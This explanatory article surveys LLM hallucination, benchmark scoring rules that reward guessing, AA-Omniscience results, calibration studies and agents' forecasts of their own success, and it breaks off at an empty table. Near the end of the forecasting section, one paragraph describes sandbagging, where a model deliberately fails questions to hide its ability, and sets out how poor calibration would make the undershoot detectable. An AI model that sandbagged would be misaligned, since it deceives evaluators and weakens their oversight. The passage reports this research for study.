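The theory also depends on what counts as an error. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the earlier version, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, defines a fact as any statement that can occur in the source of the training documents. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if it's true. The correct sum of two random 50-digit numbers would count as a hallucination. The 2025 version allows a separate standard of validity, but its result on birthdays still concerns facts that a model can only remember, not work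 out.

### Why guessing scores better

Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this by giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best answer has a chance $q$ of being right, answering earns $q$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so even guessing someone's birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

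Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. The first declines the remaining 30 and scores 70. The second guesses, gets 3 of the 30 right, and scores 73. The second model ranks higher despite giving 27 wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, and found that nine of them mark answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

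It's less clear how much of the guessing this explains. Benchmarks affect a model only if developers train or select models to do well on them. That is plausible, and rewarding a model for maths answers that pass a check creates the same incentive more directly if a wrong answer is penalised no more than a blank. But Kalai and colleagues support this part of their argument with a simple proof and a survey of benchmarks. They did not train models under different scoring rules and compare them. They also cite research on other causes. One 2024 study found that fine-tuning a model on new facts reduced hallucinations at first but later increased them.

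### Making wrong answers cost something

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering then pays on average if

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $q(1-t) > (1-q)t$, which simplifies to $q > t$. A model should therefore answer only if its chance of being right is higher than the threshold. At $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points on average, so answering is better than abstaining. An answer with a 70% chance is worth $-0.2$ points, so abstaining is better.

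| Threshold | Penalty | Value at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The American SAT used to penalize wrong answers, and so have several Indian entrance exams. Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to state the penalty, because whether a model should guess depends on how large it is. They also want existing benchmarks to adopt this rule, since a separate hallucination test would have little influence if guessing still raised scores on all the others.

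Some training experiments already use similar rewards. Ren and colleagues' reward for ordinary maths problems matches the rule for a threshold of 0.5, and the improvement in their Qwen3-8B supports the idea that rewards can reduce guessing. But they also rewarded correct labels on flawed and extremely hard problems, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement. The experiment also doesn't show that changing public benchmarks would change what developers do.

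A confidence threshold works only if the model can tell which of its answers are more likely to be right. Yona and colleagues imagine a model with 60% confidence in every answer. It should answer every question at a threshold of 0.5 and none at 0.75. The penalty changes whether the model answers, but doesn't help it tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

It's also debatable whether every test should discourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues suggest adding thresholds to SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix faults in software. But Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, says in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) that although models should never make up facts, attempts that might fail are useful when writing new features. This seems right where a failed attempt is easy to detect. A programmer can run the tests on a faulty fix, while someone who receives a wrong date may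 have no reason to check it.

Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their three categories (right, wrong and "I don't know") group a slightly wrong date with a dangerous medical error, and leave out hedging and clarifying questions. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model can still gain by guessing when the search fails.

### A benchmark that penalises guessing

AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, subtracts a point for each wrong answer. The original version had 6,000 difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). An automated system wrote them from authoritative sources, and the models answered without tools. In one question, models must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. The right answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is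 incorrect, and saying that one would need to check a table counts as not attempting the question.

If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the three main measures are

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

With a penalty of 1, answering gives a higher expected score than abstaining if the model is more than 50% sure. The prompt doesn't state this threshold, but says to answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A model that takes "confident" to mean 90% sure will follow the instructions and lose points by declining questions it would probably get right. Kalai and colleagues want to solve this problem with explicit thresholds.

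At launch, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a model that declined every question, and therefore scored zero, would have come fourth. Results on this first version also showed that models with similar knowledge can differ greatly in how much they guess. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed an accuracy of 56% for Gemini 3 Pro and 55% for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gave Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate as 88%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a net score of 33 in Artificial Analysis's April figures, which implies a rate of about 49%. Google had therefore greatly reduced guessing with almost no loss of accuracy.

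Models can also reach the same net score in different ways. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon*, GPT-6 Astra got 63% of the questions right with a hallucination rate of 51%, while Gemini 4 Argon got 51% right with a rate of 15%. Both therefore have a net score of about 44, but Astra gave about 19 wrong answers per 100 questions and Argon about 7.

### Scores in November 2026

The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, replaced or corrected others, and warns that scores are not comparable with those from the first version. The table uses figures from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* as of 1 November 2026. Values marked "about" or "at most" are calculated from the published ones.

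| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | 46 | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most 49% | at most 5% | at most 46 | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model, and Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, although a headline in Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate. Because the published figures are rounded, Fable's hallucination rate could be anywhere from 65% to 73%.

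The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's own documents also report fewer hallucinations in Argon, but complains that Google picked its comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead. Artificial Analysis' independent test is therefore better evidence that Argon guesses less, although it can't show which part of the training caused this.

Declining a question can never raise accuracy, and a cautious model gives up some right answers to avoid wrong ones. Out of every 100 questions, Fable attempted about 27 more than Carbon and got about 9 more right and 17 more wrong. If the two models knew the same facts, Fable's extra answers would be right only about a third of the time, well below the 50% needed to break even under this scoring rule. They probably know different facts, so this is only rough evidence that Fable guesses too often under it.

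Whether the extra answers are worth having depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. The next table gives the scores for the same answers under other penalties, in points per 100 questions.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | about 2 | about 45 |
| 9 | about −130 | about 17 |

Fable scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one. A penalty that small could suit a researcher who wants leads and will check them all, but not someone who will act on the answers directly. The comparison is slightly unfair to both models, because a model told that the penalty was 9 points should decline more often.

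### Why the hallucination rate does not measure calibration

Fable's rate of about 69% covers only the questions it failed to answer correctly, so it does not mean that 69% of its answers are wrong. When Fable attempts a question, it is right about three quarters of the time.

As a result, the rate depends on how much a model knows as well as how often it guesses. Suppose two models each give wrong answers to 10% of the questions. If one gets 50% right, its hallucination rate is 10/50, or 20%. If the other gets 80% right, its rate is 10/20, or 50%. The second model's rate is much higher even though it knows more and makes the same number of mistakes.

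A model with a low rate can likewise give unreliable answers. In the results that Jackson and colleagues published in 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26%, compared with 64% for Grok 4. But Haiku got 16% of the questions right and about 22% wrong, so fewer than half of the answers it gave were correct. Grok 4 was right about as often as it was wrong. According to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the first version in September 2026, at 1%.

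A perfectly calibrated model can have the worst possible hallucination rate. Suppose a model is 55% sure of each of its answers to 1,000 questions, and 55% of them are right. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, it should answer every question, which gives 550 right answers, 450 wrong ones and a net score of 10 per 100 questions. Its hallucination rate is 100% because it never declined. If it had declined every question, its hallucination rate and net score would both have been zero.

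The benchmark can't measure calibration, because that requires a confidence figure for each answer and the benchmark records only whether the model answered. It also can't show whether a model declined the right questions. To find out, a tester would have to make the model answer the questions it declined and count how many it got wrong.

Artificial Analysis also uses the benchmark in its Intelligence Index, an average of nine tests that ranks models overall. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy 10% of the total weight and one minus the hallucination rate another 5%. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues want, since wrong guesses now lower a model's score on a prominent leaderboard.

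But the formula can also lower a model's score when it learns more. With 68% right and 22% wrong, a model like Fable contributes $10 \times 0.68 + 5 \times (1 - 22/32)$, or 8.36 points, to the index. Suppose it learns the answers to another 1% of the questions, all of which it previously declined. Its accuracy rises to 69%, but its hallucination rate also rises, from 22/32 to 22/31, and its contribution falls to 8.35. Its net score would rise from 46 to 47.

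## How well confidence predicts success

AA-Omniscience records only whether a model answered. The simplest way to find out how far to trust an answer is to ask the model how sure it is. Michael and colleagues did this with 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including five that their developers marketed as reasoning models. They preregistered their analysis plan, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

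### Confidence in a finished answer

The models were overconfident by 9 percentage points on average, but the amount varied widely between the six question sets. The table gives means over the 11 models, calculated from each model's published figures.

| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | science questions | 96% | 91% |
| SAT-EN | reading comprehension | 94% | 82% |
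| BoolQ | true-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% |
| LSAT-AR | logic puzzles | 59% | 84% |
| LifeEval | guessing ages at death | 53% | 61% |
| HaluEval | judging ready-made answers, about half of them false | 52% | 69% |

(If every question counts equally, these sets give about 81% confidence and 72% accuracy, the same gap as between the paper's overall figures of 88% and 79%.)

On the two easiest sets, most models were underconfident. OpenAI's o3 got 98% of the reading questions right with an average confidence of 76%. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, which was slightly overconfident on both sets.

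The average for the logic puzzles combines two groups of models. DeepSeek-R1, o3 and both Gemini 2.5 models got at least 95% right, while the other seven got between 29% and 45%. The weaker models' confidence hardly reflected their low accuracy. GPT-4o, for example, had an average confidence of 86% and was right 36% of the time. The set is small, though, because Michael and colleagues kept only the 86 puzzles (out of 230) that every model had answered in a usable form.

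### A test with known odds

An ordinary question has one right answer, so a single reply can't show how much confidence it deserved. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to get around this. A typical question asks the model to guess when an American man who has reached the age of 25 will die, and how sure it is that the guess is within five years. Official life tables then give the actual chance. If the model guesses age $k$ and the allowed error is $r$ years, the chance is

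$$P = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that the person lives to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance that someone of that age dies before the next birthday. The allowed error was 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, so the difficulty changed while the type of question stayed the same.

The best possible guesses would be right 56.8% of the time on average, and nearly all the models came within four points of that. The models differed much more in how well they judged how likely their guesses were to be right.

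| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between confidence and true chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Confidence figures that were multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

Some of the reasoning models may have remembered the life tables. Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers used as a judge, found clear signs of this in more than 70% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Memory can't explain the whole difference, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed such signs in only one of 751 replies and still had an ECE of 0.040.

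Reasoning models have a much smaller advantage outside LifeEval. Their mean ECE was about 0.10 on BoolQ, compared with 0.12 for the chat models, and 0.06 on SciQ, compared with 0.07. LifeEval is unusual because a model can work out its chance of success from general knowledge about lifespans, so extra reasoning can improve its confidence estimates. A model has no similar calculation for checking whether it has misremembered a piece of trivia.

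### The hard-easy effect

When the models had to guess an age at death to within one year, their average confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. With 20 years of leeway, they were 80.5% confident and the true chance was 92.0%. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. Overconfidence grows as questions get harder, and on easy questions it turns into underconfidence. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described the effect in people in 1977.

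Noise alone can produce the effect, without a psychological cause such as vanity in people or an eager-to-please manner in chatbots. Any error in a model's confidence makes the figure too low on questions it will always get right and too high on questions it will always get wrong.

The same thing happens between these extremes. Suppose a model has only a vague sense of how hard each question is. It does best to stay close to its average success rate $m$ and adjust only part of the way towards the true chance $p$ for the question at hand. On average, its confidence is then

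$$c = m + k(p - m), \qquad 0 < k < 1$$

and its overconfidence is

$$c - p = (1-k)(m-p)$$

which is positive on questions harder than average and negative on easier ones. With $m = 70\%$ and $k = 0.5$, the model would be 82.5% confident on questions it gets right 95% of the time, and 52.5% confident on those it gets right 35% of the time. Such a model could be perfectly calibrated over all the questions together. The effect would appear only when a researcher sorted them by difficulty.

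A straight line through the two LifeEval results has a slope of about 0.56, so the models' confidence moved a little more than half as much as it should have. Models varied widely. Michael and colleagues measured how fast each model's overconfidence grew with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means confidence fell in step with the true chance of being right and 1 means, roughly, that it didn't change at all. Reasoning models averaged 0.17 and chat models 0.73. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so its confidence was close to 80% whether it had one year of leeway or 20.

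Noise therefore does not fully explain the weaker models' results. The question states the allowed error as a number, so a model that ignores it is not using information it was given. Michael and colleagues also think some overconfidence remains after accounting for noise, because a model can lack relevant facts without any sign that they are missing.

The effect also makes a single figure for overconfidence depend on the questions as much as on the models. A study with more reading comprehension and fewer logic puzzles could have found the same models underconfident on average.

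It also casts doubt on the popular claim that the least competent language models are the most overconfident, as the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning found in people. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (Ghosh and Panday, 2026) made this claim after testing four models. Noise would produce the same pattern, since the weakest model finds the same questions hardest. The argument also depends largely on Kimi K2. Without it, the pattern does not hold, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate of the other three models but more overconfident than Claude Haiku 4.5. The data look unreliable too. Kimi K2 supposedly got 6.6% of one multiple-choice set right, when guessing among the four options would give about 25%. The reported standard deviation of 41 for Claude Haiku 4.5's confidence is impossible for figures between 0 and 100 with a mean of 86.

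### What post-training does to confidence

Overconfidence also depends on how developers turn a base model into an assistant. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI found that the model's token probabilities were less well calibrated after post-training, and other researchers found the same in other models. These studies tested the assistants in chat format, so their results don't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the format.

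Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two. For six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, they tested the base version, the post-trained version with plain text, and the post-trained version with its chat template (the markers that show which words are the user's and which are the model's). The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They measured confidence in all four options, including those the model would not choose, so these errors aren't comparable with those Michael and colleagues reported. The table shows averages over the six models.

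| Version | Accuracy | ECE of token probabilities | ECE of stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Post-trained, plain text | 71.8% | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Post-trained, chat template | 72.9% | 0.22 | 0.61 |

Post-training causes most of the loss of calibration in the token probabilities, and the chat template causes a little more. Even base models, whose token probabilities are well calibrated, give poorly calibrated percentages when asked to write them out, as the last column shows.

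A likely cause is that training rewards models for sounding sure. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and others (2025), who found that the reward models that score replies during post-training often favour confident replies, whether or not they are right.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then looked for a more specific bias. They showed post-trained models a question with one of its four possible answers and asked how likely that answer was to be right. The answer appeared either in the user's message or in the model's own turn, as though the model had already given it. The models were more confident when it appeared in their own turn, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on how the researchers asked. When the models stated their confidence as a percentage, the difference was 35 points for Qwen3 30B but less than 2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

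Since only one of the four options is right, a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. It added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and to between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have made the totals higher for the user's answers.

The researchers suggest that a model treats its own words as evidence, on the assumption that it would not have written an answer in which it had low confidence. That inference would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answers, but in this test it had not, and three quarters of them were wrong, so the inference was bound to mislead it. The wording also changed slightly, from "the answer" to "your answer", so the position of the text was not the only difference.

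Testing models on answers they generated themselves is therefore fairer. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the models were 10 to 20 points more confident and worse calibrated when their answers were presented as their own. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias on MMLU, with a difference of 8 to 22 points.

This suggests a simple remedy: the user can paste the model's answer into a new message and ask how likely it is to be right, without mentioning where it came from. The published results show that this improves calibration, but not whether it helps a user find the wrong answers. Lowering every confidence figure by the same amount would also improve an overconfident model's calibration, without helping the user tell wrong answers from right ones.

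The bias may also have affected Michael and colleagues' results. Their HaluEval prompt told each model that the ready-made answer was its own, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave these answers an average confidence of 96%, though only about half were true.

### Equal calibration error, unequal cost

ECE treats a large error on one answer much like small errors on many, but the two may not be equivalent for a user who acts on the answers. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Large Language Model Confidence* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), which estimates how well people would do if they relied on the model's confidence.

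It uses the same penalties that Kalai and colleagues recommend for benchmarks. A user with threshold $t$ accepts an answer if the model's confidence $s$ is at least $t$, gains 1 point if it is right and loses $t/(1-t)$ points if it is wrong. BAS averages the result over users with every threshold from 0 to 1. Only those with thresholds up to $s$ accept the answer, so a right answer earns $s$ points. A wrong one earns

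$$-\int_0^s \frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = s + \ln(1-s)$$

| Confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −1.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | −3.62 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | −5.91 |

Reporting the true probability of being right gives the best expected score. A model that always reports zero confidence scores zero, because nobody with a positive threshold accepts its answers. A negative score therefore means users would have done better to ignore the model.

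Suppose two models each answer four questions and get two right. Model A's confidence is 0.7 in each right answer and 0.3 in each wrong one. Model B's confidence is 0.9 in each right answer, 0.99 in one wrong answer and 0.01 in the other. If each confidence level has its own bin, ECE is 0.30 for both models. BAS is 0.32 for model A and −0.45 for model B, which scores lower only because of its wrong answer at 0.99.

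The same thing happens with real models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Wu and colleagues got these results for two models:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | 0.681 | −2.97 |
| Mistral Medium | 20.2% | 0.688 | −1.26 |

The two are almost equally accurate and equally miscalibrated, but Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%. All 12 models in the study had negative scores on SimpleQA and positive scores on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions.

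BAS also has a weakness at very high confidence. A wrong answer at 100% would lose infinitely many points, so the definition excludes 100%, and testers have to decide what to do with a model that reports it. Raising the confidence of a single wrong answer from 99% to 99.9% lowers its score by more than two points, although few users would treat the two differently. Reporting BAS alongside ECE makes more sense than replacing one with the other.

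Wu and colleagues tested two ways to improve confidence estimates. Asking for three possible answers with a probability for each raised Llama's score from −2.97 to −0.25. Recalibrating its confidence on a separate set of graded answers raised the score to 0.024 and cut ECE to 0.015. Recalibration removed the overconfidence, but the resulting confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, since a model that gave every answer a confidence of 19.4% would also score about 0.020.

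### Forecasts before the work begins

A programmer who assigns an expensive job to an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools) would like to know beforehand whether it will succeed, so confidence in the finished answer comes too late. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested models' forecasts of their own success in three experiments.

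In the first experiment, the researchers showed models 1,140 Python programming tasks and asked them to estimate their probability of solving each one in a single attempt. They told the models not to solve the task yet and warned that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake". They then had each model attempt the tasks in separate conversations. They switched off hidden reasoning so that reasoning models could not solve a task before making a forecast.

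Every model was overconfident despite the warning. Most still did better than chance, as measured by AUROC, at separating the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. Barkan and colleagues plot the AUROC values without listing them. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and tended to have a higher AUROC, but several Llama and GPT models had a higher AUROC than most of the Claude models. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend, so models that were better at programming did not reliably predict their own success better.

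### Contracts that pay or cost a dollar

In the second experiment, the forecasts had consequences. Each model received nine contract offers, one at a time, each for one programming task. It could decline or accept each offer. If it accepted, it earned \$1 for correct code and lost \$1 for faulty code. Results stayed in the conversation so the model could learn from them, and the prompt instructed it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

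Half of the contracts were solvable, so a model would break even on average by accepting all of them or declining all of them. A model that judged every contract correctly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract. The researchers ran 512 sequences, one for every possible order of nine solvable and unsolvable tasks.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far too many contracts at first, but by the fifth it was accepting only about half, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved substantially with experience. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned roughly nothing. No model fully corrected its estimates, and every model's average forecast of success stayed above 50% even though it had failed about half the time.

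The improvement came mostly from accepting fewer contracts. Sonnet 3.5's AUROC did not rise, so it had not become better at telling the tasks it could solve from those it couldn't. A model can earn more by being choosier even if its forecasts don't improve. Suppose it accepts 100 contracts, wins 50 and loses 50. If it had declined the 50 with the lowest forecasts, and 35 of the remaining 50 were solvable, it would have made \$20.

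A model could do well on this test of self-knowledge by recognising which tasks are hard for LLMs in general, without any knowledge specific to itself. This is because, for most models, Barkan and colleagues chose the solvable tasks from those that every model had solved and the unsolvable ones from those that every model had failed.

### Do the choices follow the forecasts?

Barkan and colleagues also asked whether the models' choices made sense given the models' own forecasts. A rational contractor should accept a contract only if the estimated chance of success is above some threshold. The researchers fitted thresholds for each model at each level of accumulated profit, and nearly all decisions were consistent with them.

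A threshold also reveals how a rational contractor weighs losses against gains. Let $u(w)$ be the value that the model places on having a profit of $w$ dollars. At the threshold $p_T$, accepting and declining are equally good:

$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

If $u(0) = 0$ and $u(1) = 1$, then a threshold of $p_T$ implies $u(-1) = -p_T/(1-p_T)$. Someone who cared only about average profit would have a threshold of 50%. A threshold of 80% gives $u(-1) = -4$, so losing the first dollar would be four times as bad as winning one is good. By this measure, all the models were risk-averse.

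The poor results therefore came mainly from the forecasts. An estimated 80% chance of success implies an average profit of 60 cents on a contract. If the true chance is 50%, the model will make nothing on average, however sensibly it decides.

The high thresholds may not reflect risk aversion, because the calculation assumes that a model acts on the percentage it states. A model that tends to overstate its chances but discounts its own figures when deciding would also look risk-averse. Sonnet 3.5 would fit this explanation, because its acceptance rate fell to about half while its forecasts fell much less. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. The models also stated the percentage before the decision in the same reply, so a model could have based its decision on the number it had just written.

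Other evidence suggests that confidence does guide such choices. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters on 1,000 questions that it could decline, and found that the model's confidence predicted when it would decline, with a tipping point at about 67.5%. When the instructions set a different threshold, the model gave too much weight to its own confidence and too little to the instruction. It was too cautious at very low confidence and answered too readily at higher confidence.

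### Forecasts during a long task

The third experiment used 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified to test whether a model judges its chances better once it has seen the code and tried a few things. The model could run up to 70 commands. It estimated its chance of eventual success after each command and again after submitting its work. The experiment covered ten model configurations, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, some with reasoning switched on.

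Experience of the task did not help most of the models much. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Discrimination was significantly better after the work than at the first step in only four of the ten configurations, all four from OpenAI.

The Sonnet models' forecasts at first got better at separating successes from failures, then got worse than they were at the start. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and more slowly on tasks they would fail, so the gap between the two groups opened and then closed. Several Sonnet models improved again when the final prompt asked them to assess the submitted work. A programmer who stops an agent whenever its confidence drops would miss many failures, because confidence often rises on those tasks too.

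Barkan and colleagues expected reasoning models to do better, but the models did not. On LifeEval, by contrast, reasoning models had by far the best calibration. The difference may be due to the tasks, because a model can calculate the odds of someone dying within a range of ages but has nothing from which to calculate the odds that a repair has a hidden fault. In the agent results, success meant passing the benchmark's tests, so a model that was confident in a sound repair would count as overconfident if a faulty test rejected it.

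*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (October 2026) applied BAS to agents and also found severe overconfidence. On failed attempts, both the agents' stated confidence and the confidence estimated from repeated samples were close to the maximum, which produced large negative scores. The newest models Barkan and colleagues tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so their model rankings may no longer hold for the leading systems of late 2026.

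Poor forecasts can also hinder harmful behaviour such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores low on a test to hide its ability. Suppose a model's target is 60 correct answers out of 100, and it predicts that its accuracy would be 90% if it tried. It would then fail a third of the questions on purpose. If its true accuracy is 60%, it will get only about 40 right. Barkan and colleagues think such an undershoot would probably be detectable, a protection that better calibration would remove.

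### How people compare

People are also poor judges of their own performance, so overconfidence alone doesn't set these models apart. Trent Cash, Daniel Oppenheimer and two colleagues (2025) asked people and LLMs to predict their results on tasks such as answering trivia questions and identifying hand-drawn pictures, and then to judge their performance afterwards. According to Barkan and colleagues, the models were usually at least as good as people at predicting their results and at separating successes from failures. Their AUROC was similar to that of the models in the programming experiments.

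People may adjust their confidence to difficulty and experience better than models do. Barkan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xu and others in which models' confidence changed less with a question's difficulty than people's did. In both that study and the one by Cash and colleagues, many models were more overconfident after answering than before, which fits the Sonnet models' growing confidence during long tasks.

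No one has yet measured people's calibration on the long programming tasks, where a comparison with models would be most useful to anyone deciding whether to give work to an agent. Barkan and colleagues point out that such a study would cost far more than a trivia test. They also suggest comparing models with the small minority of people who are well calibrated, since matching the average person is a low standard.

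## What the failures show about general reasoning

People make arithmetic mistakes and misjudge their own chances of success, and nobody concludes that people can't reason. Sceptics think that LLMs' failures are stronger evidence of an inability to reason. They cite errors in long sums, failures on puzzles as they grow larger, the contrast with models' performance in advanced mathematics, or mistakes that a model doesn't notice. Each argument also relies on a claim about what general reasoning requires, and that claim is often weaker than the evidence cited.

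### Does a wrong sum mean a missing rule?

The simplest argument concerns addition:

1. Anyone who has the rule for addition can add numbers of any length.
2. LLMs make more mistakes as the numbers get longer.
3. Therefore LLMs don't have the rule, and they get short sums right by matching patterns.

Dziri and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their multiplication tests in 2023. Bie and colleagues make a weaker claim and point out that modern network designs can in principle add exactly.

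The first premise, as stated, isn't true even of people. A bookkeeper who gets one column in a thousand wrong will get nearly 10% of 100-digit sums wrong, but she still knows how to add. Without paper, most people would lose track long before 100 digits. Bie and colleagues write that AI systems "fail to keep pace with kindergartners" at simple tasks, but they tested no people, and no kindergartner could add two 50-digit numbers mentally.

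Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965. English speakers know the grammar of their language, but they sometimes say "swimmed" and get lost in sentences with several nested clauses because their memory and attention are limited. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines.

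If every failure could count as a lapse of performance, no result would show that a competence was missing. Firestone proposes removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but when researchers showed them puppet shows, they stared longer at objects that floated without support. Poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew. Chimpanzees don't speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which suggests that chimpanzees lack a linguistic competence that humans have.

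Firestone also recommends testing people under the same limits as a machine. For addition, that would mean showing people two 50-digit numbers and asking them to say the sum aloud from left to right, without a pencil. Comparisons between people and models are often unequal in other ways too. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that people in experiments may get instructions and practice trials, while models get only the question.

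A student who cheats can pass a test without knowing the material, and an anxious one can fail despite knowing it. According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), psychologists allow for both possibilities in people, but LLM researchers almost always use the distinction between performance and knowledge to discount successes. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", which means scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) suggests that a consistent tester would either play down slips for both models and people or count them for both under matched conditions.

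### A missing rule or a noisy one

Researchers can better judge whether a model lacks a rule or applies one unreliably by looking at the types of errors it makes, how errors increase with problem length, and how writing out the steps affects them.

If a model adds by a rule but applies it imprecisely, it should fail where a small error changes the result. Close-carry errors fit this pattern, although looking only a short way ahead for carries would also cause them. Shifted-operand errors fit less well because they depend on how the tokenizer groups digits, which has nothing to do with addition. They may still come from misreading the input rather than from faulty addition, since people also misalign long numbers written without commas.

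The way errors increase with problem length is clearer evidence about small models. The accuracy of the small models that Barman and colleagues fine-tuned collapsed just beyond their training lengths, as it would if they had no general rule. The commercial models' accuracy declined more gradually. Several studies found a steeper decline than independent errors would produce, but this doesn't necessarily mean that a rule is missing.

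*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that needs almost no thought. Each model got a list of five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its value and added it to a running total. Five of the seven models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without written steps, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

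The researchers then edited the conversation to include wrong totals. The more errors the history contained, the more often the models got turn 100 wrong, even though a turn counted as correct if the model added properly to its own previous total. Larger models showed the same effect. Sinha and colleagues call it self-conditioning and suggest that a network trained to predict likely text tends to continue an error-filled record with more errors. A model's error rate can therefore rise during a long task without any change in the rules it has learned.

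The models did much better when they wrote out their steps. Without written steps, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, both very large models, couldn't reliably add more than six values in one turn. The next table shows how many values the leading reasoning models could add in one turn with at least 80% accuracy.

| Model | Additions in one turn |
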